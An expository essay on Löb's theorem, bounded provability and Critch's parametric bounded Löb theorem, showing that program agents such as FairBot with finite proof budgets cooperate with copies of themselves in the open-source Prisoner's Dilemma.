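# Infinite and finite reasoners: do the paradoxes of self-reference disappear under resource bounds?

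## Provability, Löb's theorem and the length of proofs

Reasoners with unlimited computation cannot certify that their own reasoning is sound, and two such programs that can read each other's code can cooperate on the basis of an argument that looks circular. Actual reasoners have limited time and memory. In 2016, the mathematician Andrew Critch wondered whether these oddities also appear in them or arise only with unlimited computation.

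The oddities come from mathematical logic, which has dealt with self-reference since Kurt Gödel's 1931 work. Logic is a narrow source of facts about reasoners in general. Critch defends using it in his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2*, arguing that formal systems are merely the first self-reflective systems simple enough for anyone to prove theorems about.

### How arithmetic encodes its own proofs

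A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A computer must be able to check whether a formula is an axiom, whether a step follows a rule, and therefore whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its basic axioms govern zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. PA also has induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms because there is one induction axiom for every property the language can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that recognising one is still a routine mechanical task.

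T ⊢ p means that the theory T proves p. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Consistency matters because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

The formulas of PA are about numbers, but Gödel showed how to use them to express facts about proofs. He gave a code number to every formula and also to every proof, since a proof is a finite sequence of formulas. There is then an arithmetical formula that is true of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the formula coded by the second. Putting "there is a number such that" in front of it gives the provability box, so □p is the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a proof of p, however long.

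Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes T ⊢ p, an assertion about the theory made from outside it, from □p, a sentence inside the theory that can be used in its proofs. If T proves p, then T also proves □p, because T can check the proof of p by calculation. But if T does not prove p, there is no general reason why T should prove ¬□p, since no calculation can check infinitely many candidate proofs.

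Self-reference comes in through the diagonal lemma. Take any formula G(x) with one open place x. The lemma guarantees a sentence ψ such that

T ⊢ ψ ↔ G(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. The construction needs only mechanical substitution. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the same formula with its own code number in the open place. This function is computable, so T can express it. Now let β(x) be the formula G(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). Unpacking the definition, ψ amounts to G(e(⌜β⌝)). But e(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the same construction with extra open places for parameters.

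People often describe ψ as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this description, because the lemma guarantees only that ψ and G(⌜ψ⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The construction is also not circular, since ψ is an ordinary formula that one could write out in full.

### Löb's theorem

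Gödel's own application was a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. If PA is consistent, that sentence has no proof in PA, and so it is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. It could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and nothing obvious decides between the two. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, was that such a sentence is always provable. It follows from a more general result:

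**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □p → p, then T ⊢ p.

Here T is PA or a theory that extends it. The hypothesis, "if p is provable, then p", looks like the least a reasoner could believe about its own methods. Critch uses the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. The claim "if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" seems harmless, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove this claim only if it can prove the Riemann Hypothesis itself.

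The proof needs three facts about the box, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. T can check any actual proof.
- D2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- D3: T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is D1 again, carried out inside T.

Suppose T ⊢ □p → p. The argument below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with a few steps spelled out. Every line is a theorem of T.

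1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p), for a suitable ψ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → p)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → p), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □p, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → p, from line 6 and the hypothesis □p → p.
8. ψ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by D1.
10. p, from lines 7 and 9.

The sentence ψ is similar to the one in Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then p", from which a careless reasoner can derive any p. When provability replaces truth, the derivation stops at line 6, where it has reached □p but needs p. The theorem's hypothesis, that the theory proves □p → p, supplies the missing step. A theory that proved □p → p for every p would therefore prove every p, as in Curry's paradox.

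Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where p is a contradiction, ⊥. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem T would prove ⊥. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the limitation from contradictions to every sentence. Reflection is the principle that whatever a theory proves is true, and T can prove the instance of reflection for p, □p → p, only if it already proves p, so the instance never helps T prove p.

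PA is still trustworthy despite this. Its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers, and a person can argue for that, or prove it in a stronger theory, but the argument cannot be carried out within PA.

### Counting symbols

The box ranges over all numbers, including codes of proofs too long for any physical computer to store, so nothing above limits the size of a proof. To set a limit, Critch measures proofs in characters rather than lines, because even a three-line proof can have a line too long for any machine to store. The bounded box □_k p is the sentence that p has a proof of at most k characters.

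The length of a proof now depends on how the theory writes numbers. Textbook PA writes 5 as zero with five successor strokes, so a number k takes about k symbols. Critch's proof system writes numbers in binary, where 5 is 101 and k takes about lg k symbols (lg is the logarithm to base 2). It also allows abbreviations, so a long numeral or formula need appear only once in a proof. The number 10^100 has 333 binary digits, but in successor strokes it would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. In binary, a sentence of ordinary length can therefore be about the existence of proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, and a program that searches for proofs up to that length needs only 333 digits of its source code to state the limit. A proof about what the search will find may then be far shorter than the limit, so that the search itself can find it. In successor strokes, writing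 the limit would take as many symbols as the search allows for a whole proof.

With k fixed, there are only finitely many candidate proofs, so T can always settle whether □_k p holds by checking them all, which it cannot always do for the unbounded box. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, caution against treating a failed search for a proof of p as a proof of ¬p. A failed search up to k symbols shows only that p has no proof that short, and p may still be true, or even have a longer proof. T can also prove that the search fails, but that proof may be longer than k symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^100 strings of length 100, so a proof that rules them out one at a time would need at least that many steps.

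Löb's argument also raises a question about proof length. If T proves □p → p in k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of p require? Levine lists this as an open problem, and notes that the argument would turn "from a possibility theorem into a budget" if there were a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for even one standard system.

### Programs that read each other's code

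The most striking use of Löb's theorem outside logic is in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without communicating. With the payoffs that Critch uses (player 1's payoff first), the game is:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by one unit and lowers the other player's by two, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both would nevertheless prefer mutual cooperation.

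In the open-source version the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. This can make cooperation stable even without any logic. CliqueBot is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and anyone who enters a different program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so neither side gains by switching. But the arrangement is brittle, because adding a comment to one copy or rewriting it in another programming language makes the two defect against each other for no good reason. The obvious repair is to have each program run the other to see what it does, but this leads to an endless regress.

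*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program that responds to its opponent's behaviour instead of its text. This program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. Its behaviour against a copy of itself is much less clear, because each copy's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's, and mutual defection seems as consistent with the definition as mutual cooperation.

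Löb's theorem settles the matter in favour of cooperation. Call the two copies FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA can verify from the definitions that

- □A → B, because a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates is what makes FairBot₂ cooperate;
- □B → A, for the same reason the other way round.

Suppose there were a proof of "A and B". It would yield a proof of A and a proof of B, so □A and □B would both hold, and from these B and A follow. PA can carry out this reasoning, and so

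PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with A ∧ B in place of p, so PA ⊢ A ∧ B. The proofs the two FairBots need therefore exist, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft.

No FairBot has to go first, and the proof doesn't involve an endless regress of "FairBot₁ proves that FairBot₂ proves that...". The FairBots cooperate rather than defect because cooperation is the action that requires a proof, and Löb's theorem shows that this proof exists. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do FairBots that search for proofs in different formal theories, provided the theories share enough arithmetic for the argument to work. One of them can even use PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This cooperation is a Löbian effect, a behaviour of a reasoner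 that follows from Löb's theorem or a bounded form of it.

FairBot, as it stands, is not a runnable program. To defect, it would have to establish that no proof exists among infinitely many candidates, and a literal search against a defecting opponent would never end. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic, which "cooperate" when they are true. They expected finite versions to behave similarly if the limits were large enough, and the purpose of Critch's paper was to prove this for FairBots that halt.

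### Four things to limit

A reasoner can be bounded in several ways. A limit on proof length, also called a proof budget, caps the number of symbols in the proofs that an agent can search or check. A limit on running time caps the number of steps its computation may take. Proof length and running time can differ greatly. A blind search through every string of k symbols takes a number of steps exponential in k, while a program that constructs a proof without searching may write out a very long one quickly. A limit on running time also applies to agents that never use proofs, such as those that predict an opponent by simulating it.

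A limit on the time horizon caps how far ahead an agent has to guarantee good behaviour, measured in steps or in generations of successor programs. The agent can still have unlimited computation at each step.

The strength of an agent's axioms is a separate matter from its computing power. Barasz and colleagues work with a tower of theories in which PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. When FairBot meets DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot defects too, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Yet PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because this would amount to proving that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could only also prove that DefectBot cooperates if it were inconsistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove in a few lines that FairBot defects.

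PrudentBot, an agent in Barasz and colleagues' paper, depends on this difference. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against a program that cooperates with everyone, which FairBot fails to do. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would not cooperate with a copy of itself, and more computing time would not help, because the proof it needs requires an axiom that PA lacks.

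## The suggestion that infinity is to blame

No computer can run FairBot as it stands, and replacing its endless search with a cleverer method would not help. Suppose a program D could decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it. If a program P halts, PA has a proof of this that lists the steps of the run. If P runs forever, PA has no proof that it halts, assuming PA is sound. D could therefore determine whether any given P halts by checking whether PA proves "P halts". Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

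Critch's biggest complaint about the paper by Barasz and colleagues, made in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, was that its "agents" are abstract functions that no machine can compute, not algorithms. The paper defines them by a condition they must satisfy instead of constructing them. Any real proof search has to stop somewhere, so a real agent could at most cooperate when it finds a proof no longer than some limit K. Critch asked whether the odd behaviour came from giving the agents infinite resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked at the time, reports that some readers also objected to the use of halting oracles (imaginary devices that correctly answer whether any program halts) and doubted that all the results would carry over to finite computation.

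Löb's theorem guarantees that an unlimited FairBot can prove its copy will cooperate, though such a proof seems impossible at first. If the proof depends on infinity, as the hypothesis implies, a FairBot with a finite proof budget should find no such proof and defect against its copy.

### Hotels and fractals

Critch gave two analogies for how infinity could make such a difference. The first is Hilbert's Hotel, which has infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, all occupied. When a new guest arrives, the manager asks the guest in each room n to move to room n + 1. Everyone still has a room, and room 1 is free. The rule pairs the set {1, 2, 3, ...} one to one with {2, 3, 4, ...}, which is only part of it. In a full hotel with 100 rooms, this fails because the guest in room 100 has nowhere to go. A proper part of a set of 100 things has at most 99 members, so it can't be paired one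 to one with the whole set.

The second analogy is with fractals. Cutting the middle quarter out of a solid triangle leaves three triangles of half the width, and repeating this in each of them forever produces the Sierpinski triangle. It consists of three exact half-size copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller ones. A digital picture cannot contain exact smaller copies of itself in this way. If the picture is 1,024 pixels wide, a half-size copy inside it is 512 pixels wide and has a quarter as many pixels, so it leaves out the finest detail. After ten halvings the copy is a single pixel.

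In both cases, a thing can contain a part that matches the whole because it is infinite. Critch suggested that an "infinite reasoner" might similarly contain a model of itself and reason about itself "more completely" than any finite reasoner could.

### What a limited FairBot can prove about itself

He also had a more technical argument. Take a FairBot that searches for proofs of at most 10^100 symbols, and let p be the sentence "this FairBot cooperates with its copy". From the program's code, PA can prove

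□_k p → p, with k = 10^100.

Löb's theorem requires □p → p, a stronger statement because it covers proofs of every length. If the shortest proof of p had 10^100 + 1 symbols, □p would be true, but the program would never find the proof and would defect. The code therefore does not guarantee the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, and the usual argument for cooperation does not apply.

PA might still prove □p → p in some other way. This FairBot always halts, so PA can in principle settle p by calculating what the program does. If the program cooperates, PA proves p, and □p → p follows trivially. If it defects, PA proves ¬p, and by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove □p → p unless it is inconsistent. So a consistent PA proves □p → p only if the program cooperates, which is what the proof was meant to establish. Critch's argument removes the original proof of cooperation, but it gives no reason to think the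 program defects.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion took place, made a broader objection to a different agent, one that searched for proofs of up to a million characters. The commenter argued that Löb's theorem could not apply to this agent because the theorem is about systems closed under deduction, in which any two theorems can be combined into further theorems, however long the proofs become. The agent's inventor conceded that the bounded case was more "finicky" and referred to Critch's paper, which had come out by then.

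The commenter was right about the sentences that such an agent can prove. If a proof of A → B and a proof of A each have 600,000 characters, combining them gives a proof of B that is over the limit, and B may have no shorter proof. Löb's argument combines proofs in this way, so it fails if every step has the same limit. But the theory in which the agent searches also has longer proofs, and a version of the argument can let the limit grow from one step to the next.

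Replacing □ with □_k in the statement of Löb's theorem would not work either. For every sentence q and every k, PA proves □_k q → q. If q has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves q and therefore the implication. If q has no such proof, PA can prove that by checking every candidate, and the implication again follows. So if proving □_k q → q were enough to prove q, PA would prove every sentence.

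Another LessWrong commenter ran into this problem under a post about the robust cooperation result. The commenter doubted that a FairBot with a gigantic but finite limit on proof length would cooperate with itself, because the implication "if there is a proof within the limit, then it is true" was provable for defection as well as for cooperation. For cooperation, the implication has a short proof from the program's code. For defection, the commenter's proof had to check every candidate proof, so it would probably be longer than the limit. The commenter soon withdrew the objection and proposed repeating Löb's proof with a smaller limit inside the self-referential sentence. A reply added that a bounded theorem needs two limits, one for the proofs that the hypothesis is about and another for the proof of the hypothesis.

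### Copies and descriptions

The hotel and the fractal have a different weakness as analogies, because both are about containing a copy. A program can make use of its complete source code without containing a copy of it. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. In it, `%r` marks where a piece of text goes, with quotation marks around it, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single `%`. The second line inserts the template into itself and prints the result, which is the two lines above.

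The program has 39 characters, not counting the line break, and the template between the quotation marks has 21. The program uses this shorter text twice, once as a quotation and once as code. It could not contain all of its own text as a part, for the same reason that the 100-room hotel cannot take another guest. The program also does not have to print the resulting text. If the second line prints `len(s % s)` instead, and the template changes to match, the program prints 50, the number of characters in its new code, including the line break.

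Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, generalises the trick. It says that for any program F that takes a program's code and a second input, there is a program R that, given any input y, produces the same result as F given R's code and y. R can therefore do with its own code whatever F does with the code it is given.

The proof is short. For any program x with two inputs, let fix(x) be the code of the program you get by permanently setting x's first input to x's own code. Let N be the program that takes x and y, computes fix(x), and runs F on fix(x) and y. Let R be the program whose code is fix(N). By the definition of fix, running R on y means running N on N's own code and y. N then runs F on fix(N) and y, and fix(N) is R's code.

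The diagonal lemma does the same with formulas instead of programs. Barasz and colleagues use "quining" informally for both, and their FairBot refers to itself this way. The whole construction is finite. In the plain version, R is roughly twice as long as F, plus a fixed overhead, so a reasoner with limited memory can still have a complete description of itself.

A program with a finite run cannot, however, simulate that whole run one step at a time and then use the result. If the run takes N steps, simulating it takes at least N steps and using the result takes at least one more, so N would have to be at least N + 1. Pairing each step of the run with the step that simulates it would match the run with a proper part of itself, as in Hilbert's Hotel, which is impossible for a finite run. Unlimited time does not help either, because each simulation has to wait for the one inside it and none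 ever returns an answer. Critch's analogy works well for reasoners that try to know themselves by simulating themselves.

We can prove things about a program without reproducing its run. Consider a program that checks every number up to 10^100 for some property, then prints 1 if it finds an example and 0 if it doesn't. No computer could finish the run, but a few lines are enough to prove that the program would print either 0 or 1. The proof refers to the program by its code, so the proof's length depends on the argument and on the length of the code. Similarly, we can prove directly from the limited FairBot's code that it cooperates if its search succeeds. So a program's inability to contain an exact copy of itself does not prevent it from proving things about itself, but we still have to show that the proof FairBot needs is short enough to find.

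### Opinion before the bounded theorem

People had worked on finite versions well before Critch's posts. In 2010, the LessWrong post *AI cooperation in practice* posed a puzzle about a program that checks all proofs up to some huge size, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. The poster, who uses the name Cousin it, believed that the program returns 1 and put a proof on the forum's wiki under the same title. The proof follows that of Löb's theorem in twelve steps, with a series of increasing length limits. Cousin it had studied the subject for only four days and warned that the proof was probably wrong or incomplete.

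Readers asked about the argument's weak points. One asked whether the argument might force one of the inner limits above the program's overall limit, however large that was. The only answer was a rough one, that the required length grows with the complexity of describing the limits and not with their size. Another reader couldn't see how a proof could fit within a limit when evaluating the self-referential statement step by step would take far longer. The reply was that the limit had to accommodate the statement's size and not its execution time, which again relies on the difference between describing a computation and running it.

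Participants in the same discussion also raised a practical doubt unrelated to infinity. Cousin it guessed that the relevant proof would be about 10,000 symbols long, so a search would have to try something like 2^10,000 candidates. Another commenter estimated that a blind search could reach a length of about 50 on a home computer, 100 with a worldwide effort, and 500 with a computer the size of the universe. These are guesses, but the gap is so wide that their accuracy hardly matters. Cousin it suggested that programs could try shortcuts first and run the full search only if those failed. That might help two cooperators find their proof, but against an opponent that always defects, the program would still have to search to the end. A finite FairBot might therefore behave as the theory predicts but take too long to be useful in practice.

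In 2012 the same author drafted a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which appears with readers' objections in *Some comments*. The draft claims that, for a suitable computable function f, if a theory T proves in n symbols that "S has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" implies S, then T proves S. This version has the two limits that the bounded case requires. One reader objected that f grows so fast that n symbols could not describe the number f(n). That is correct if the theory must write the number in digits, but a theory that can define f can refer to f(n) by a much shorter expression.

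Barasz and colleagues were more confident about finite versions, because they regarded bounded variants of Löb's theorem as "well-known among logicians". They did not work out how large the limits had to be and acknowledged that even the finite versions might need intractably long computations.

Critch had heard similar expectations from people he knew, but he had never seen a proof that satisfied him. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* explains that people sometimes leave a belief unwritten because it is hard to write up, and that this can be because the belief is false. The closest existing work was by the logician Pavel Pudlák, on statements that a theory has no short proof of a contradiction. Critch thought it would almost have been enough to cite that work, but the sentences about these agents often include the proof length. For example, "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its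 copy" is a different sentence for each k, so raising the limit to allow a longer proof also changes what has to be proved. Critch devised his parametric bounded Löb theorem to deal with this, and used it to show that FairBots with large enough finite limits do cooperate.

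## Two programs that each wait for a proof that the other cooperates

FairBot_k is a version of FairBot that searches every string of at most k symbols for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Unlike the FairBot of Barasz and colleagues, FairBot_k always halts.

The budget matters even against simple opponents. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, but any proof of this takes more than ten symbols, so FairBot_10 defects against it. With a large enough budget, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider an equally simple fact, that a program which always defects will defect. They think a hardworking undergraduate could write out the proof by hand, and that a billion characters would be enough in any reasonable proof language.

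As with the unlimited FairBot, no opponent can exploit FairBot_k if the theory is sound. It is harder to determine what FairBot_k does against a copy of itself.

### The argument for mutual defection

Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. To prove that the second copy cooperates, the first has to prove that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates, which depends on the first finding a proof about the second, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so it could not fit into k symbols. If every proof had to follow the chain, both searches would fail and both copies would defect.

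Critch and colleagues describe two other ways people get stuck. Some try to reduce the problem to smaller budgets, as one solves a repeated game by starting from the last round. But FairBot_k looks for proofs about FairBot_k, so its choice doesn't depend on what FairBots with smaller budgets would do. Others notice that both outcomes look consistent, since the programs would cooperate if their searches succeeded and defect if they failed, and conclude that the question has no answer. It must have one, because the programs are deterministic and halt.

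Critch reports that everyone he asked, dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, got the question wrong at first, as he did. They either predicted defection or predicted cooperation for a faulty reason, such as that both programs would do better that way. In later talks to a total of about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from talks and conversations, and people who confer before answering don't give independent answers. Cousin it had guessed correctly about a similar program in 2010.

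The regress argument assumes that a proof of cooperation must follow the two searches through all their levels. Löb's theorem avoids this in the unbounded case by using a sentence that refers to its own provability. The bounded case needs a version of the theorem that tracks proof length.

### Löb's theorem with a parameter

Here T is a theory such as PA, with binary numerals and abbreviations, and ∀k means "for every number k".

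**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one open place k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If

T ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)),

then there is a number k̂ such that

T ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

The hypothesis requires a single proof that covers every k. This is how Critch avoids the problem that, for a fixed k, PA proves □_k q → q for every sentence q. Those separate proofs can get longer as k grows, so they don't combine into one finite proof for all k.

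The original theorem is the special case where p doesn't mention k and f(k) = k. The hypothesis then amounts to □p → p, because a proof of any length is within some limit. The conclusion becomes that T proves p.

Let E(a) be the number of symbols that T needs to verify a proof of length a. Critch calls E the proof expansion function. He requires f to grow fast enough that f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c lg k), for every constant c. If E is linear, say E(a) = 10a, then f must outgrow every multiple of lg k, as both k and (lg k)² do.

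Some such condition is necessary. The sentence p(k) contains the numeral for k, which takes about lg k symbols. If f(k) were half of lg k, in a system where a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves, no proof of p(k) could fit within the limit, and T could prove this. The hypothesis would then hold for every formula p, including false ones, because □_{f(k)} p(k) would never be true.

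### Rules for boxes with limits

The proof uses four rules. Three of them are the derivability conditions D1 to D3 with lengths added, and quantifier distribution is new.

- Bounded necessitation: if T proves A in at most a symbols, then T ⊢ □_a A.
- Implication distribution: T ⊢ □_a(A → B) → (□_b A → □_{a+b+c} B), where c is a constant.
- Quantifier distribution: if T proves ∀k φ(k) in N symbols, then T ⊢ ∀k □_{C+2N+lg k} φ(k), where C is a constant.
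- Bounded inner necessitation: T ⊢ □_a A → □_{E(a)} □_a A.

The quantifier distribution rule makes large budgets useful. To prove φ(K) for a particular K, we copy the general proof, define an abbreviation for φ, and write the abbreviation followed by the numeral for K. The abbreviation needs fewer than N/2 symbols and appears twice, so it adds at most N symbols, and the numeral adds lg K. Raising K from a million to 10^100 therefore adds only about 313 symbols to the proof.

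Critch expects E to be linear for real theorem provers. If each line of a proof points to the earlier lines it uses, checking the line means comparing strings, which takes time proportional to their length.

### The proof

We need two more limits between lg k and f(k). The limit g(k) goes inside the self-referential sentence, and h(k) is for a proof that verifies another proof of g(k) symbols. So g(k) must outgrow lg k, h(k) must outgrow E(g(k)), and f(k) must outgrow h(k). Critch suggests

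g(k) = √(lg k · E⁻¹(f(k))) and h(k) = √(f(k) · E(g(k))),

both rounded down. Each is the geometric mean of the two functions it has to lie between.

We assume the theorem's hypothesis. T proves each line below for every k, or for every k above the threshold where one is given. O(lg k) stands for a fixed number of symbols plus a fixed multiple of lg k. The lines match those of the unbounded proof one by one, although Critch puts some of them in a different order.

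1. ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)), for a suitable formula ψ, by the diagonal lemma with k as a parameter.
2. □_{O(lg k)} (ψ(k) → (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k))), from line 1 by bounded necessitation and quantifier distribution.
3. □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k)+O(lg k)} (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)), from line 2 by implication distribution.
4. □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → (□_{h(k)} □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k)+h(k)+O(lg k)} p(k)), from line 3 by implication distribution again.
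5. □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{h(k)} □_{g(k)} ψ(k), by bounded inner necessitation, once k is large enough that E(g(k)) ≤ h(k).
6. □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k), from lines 4 and 5, once k is also large enough that g(k) + h(k) + O(lg k) ≤ f(k). Let k₂ be a number beyond which both inequalities hold.
7. □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k) for k > k₂, from line 6 and the hypothesis.
8. ψ(k) for k > k₂, from lines 1 and 7.
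9. □_{g(k)} ψ(k) for k > k̂, from line 8, as explained below.
10. p(k) for k > k̂, from lines 7 and 9.

Line 9 sets the threshold. Lines 1 to 8 form a single proof of some fixed length N that covers every k above k₂. By quantifier distribution, ψ(k) then has a proof of at most C + 2N + lg k symbols for each such k. The sentence ψ(k) is about proofs of at most g(k) symbols. Since g(k) outgrows lg k, there is a number k̂ beyond which C + 2N + lg k is less than g(k), so the proof of ψ(k) fits within the limit stated in ψ(k) itself.

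For FairBots, ψ(k) amounts to "if this sentence has a short enough proof, both copies cooperate". The proof of ψ(k) uses only the fact that a successful search leads to cooperation. It doesn't require tracing one copy's search inside the other's, so the infinite chain doesn't arise.

### Bounded FairBots

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates. T can read this off the code for all k at once, so

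T ⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).

The parametric theorem implies that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold k̂. It requires only that a proof of cooperation within the length bound implies cooperation, which FairBot_k's code guarantees. The ordinary theorem requires the stronger □p → p, which covers proofs of any length.

*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* concludes that infinite computational resources "are not to blame for the weirdness". The theorem supports this for FairBot's cooperation with itself, because above a minimum budget the outcome is the same as without a bound.

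These programs halt, so we can run them. Suppose that two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment, so that neither answer can affect the other. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, so it seems to favour defection, which would earn 3 instead of 2 if the other answer stayed the same. Critch replies that it is logically impossible for one to defect while the other cooperates. If any program defects against FairBot, a sound theory has no proof that the program cooperates, so FairBot defects too and the program cannot earn 3.

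The two programs need not be copies or have the same budget, but unequal budgets can create a difficulty. The code of FairBot_n contains the number n, so a sentence about this code takes more than lg n symbols. If lg n is larger than m, FairBot_m doesn't have enough symbols to write down the statement it has to prove.

Critch therefore lets each program search for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. If that code has length ℓ, the limit is k + G(ℓ) symbols, where G is an increasing function. He calls a program A_k G-fair if T proves that A_k cooperates whenever "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof within this limit. The definition doesn't restrict how the program is written. For any G-fair programs A_k and B_k, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r.

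The allowance must satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f grows fast enough for the parametric theorem but more slowly than k. If E is linear, we can take f(k) = (lg k)². Then 6f(2^ℓ) = 6ℓ², so an allowance of 7ℓ² symbols is enough.

To prove this, let p(k) be "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k", and suppose that p(k) has a proof of f(k) symbols. Quantifier distribution, used once for m and once for n, turns it into a proof about two particular programs with at most

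3C + 4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n

symbols. B_n can search up to n symbols plus its allowance for the code of A_m. That code is longer than lg m, so the allowance is greater than 6f(m). For large m and n the proof therefore fits, and B_n cooperates. The same reasoning applies to A_m. So T proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all large k, and the parametric theorem does the rest.

Critch has both programs search for proofs in the same theory T. Unbounded FairBots can also cooperate when they use different theories, but his theorem doesn't cover a bounded version of this.

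### How large the threshold might be

Critch proves that k̂ exists but does not calculate it. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot_k as an open problem. As a first step, he suggests writing two specific agents for a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

This example uses assumed numbers, not ones from an actual proof system, to show what the required size of k depends on. Let f(k) = k and E(a) = 10a, and suppose that the core proof, lines 1 to 8, takes N = 10^6 symbols. The constants are small enough to ignore, and the overhead in line 6 is at most about 2N. The table gives the value of k at which each inequality starts to hold.

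| Choice of g and h | Line 5: 10g ≤ h | Line 6: g + h + 2N ≤ k | Line 9: 2N + lg k < g |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = k/100, h = k/2 | always | about 4 × 10^6 | about 2 × 10^8 |
| g and h as Critch suggests | about 60 | about 2 × 10^6 | about 10^12 |
| g = k/12, h = 10k/12 | always | about 2.4 × 10^7 | about 2.4 × 10^7 |

With g = k/100, the threshold is about 2 × 10^8, because k/100 has to reach two million. Critch's formula gives g(k) = √(lg k · k/10), which doesn't reach two million until k is about 10^12. He chose the formula to work for any f and E that meet his conditions. The fixed fractions in the other two rows don't meet his conditions on g and h, but the proof uses only the three inequalities, and these hold.

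All of these thresholds are far below Critch's example budget of 10^100, and this doesn't depend much on the guess about N. If the core proof took a billion symbols, the first choice would give a threshold of 2 × 10^11 and Critch's would give about 7 × 10^17. The guess about E matters more, as the Lean version of the theorem below shows.

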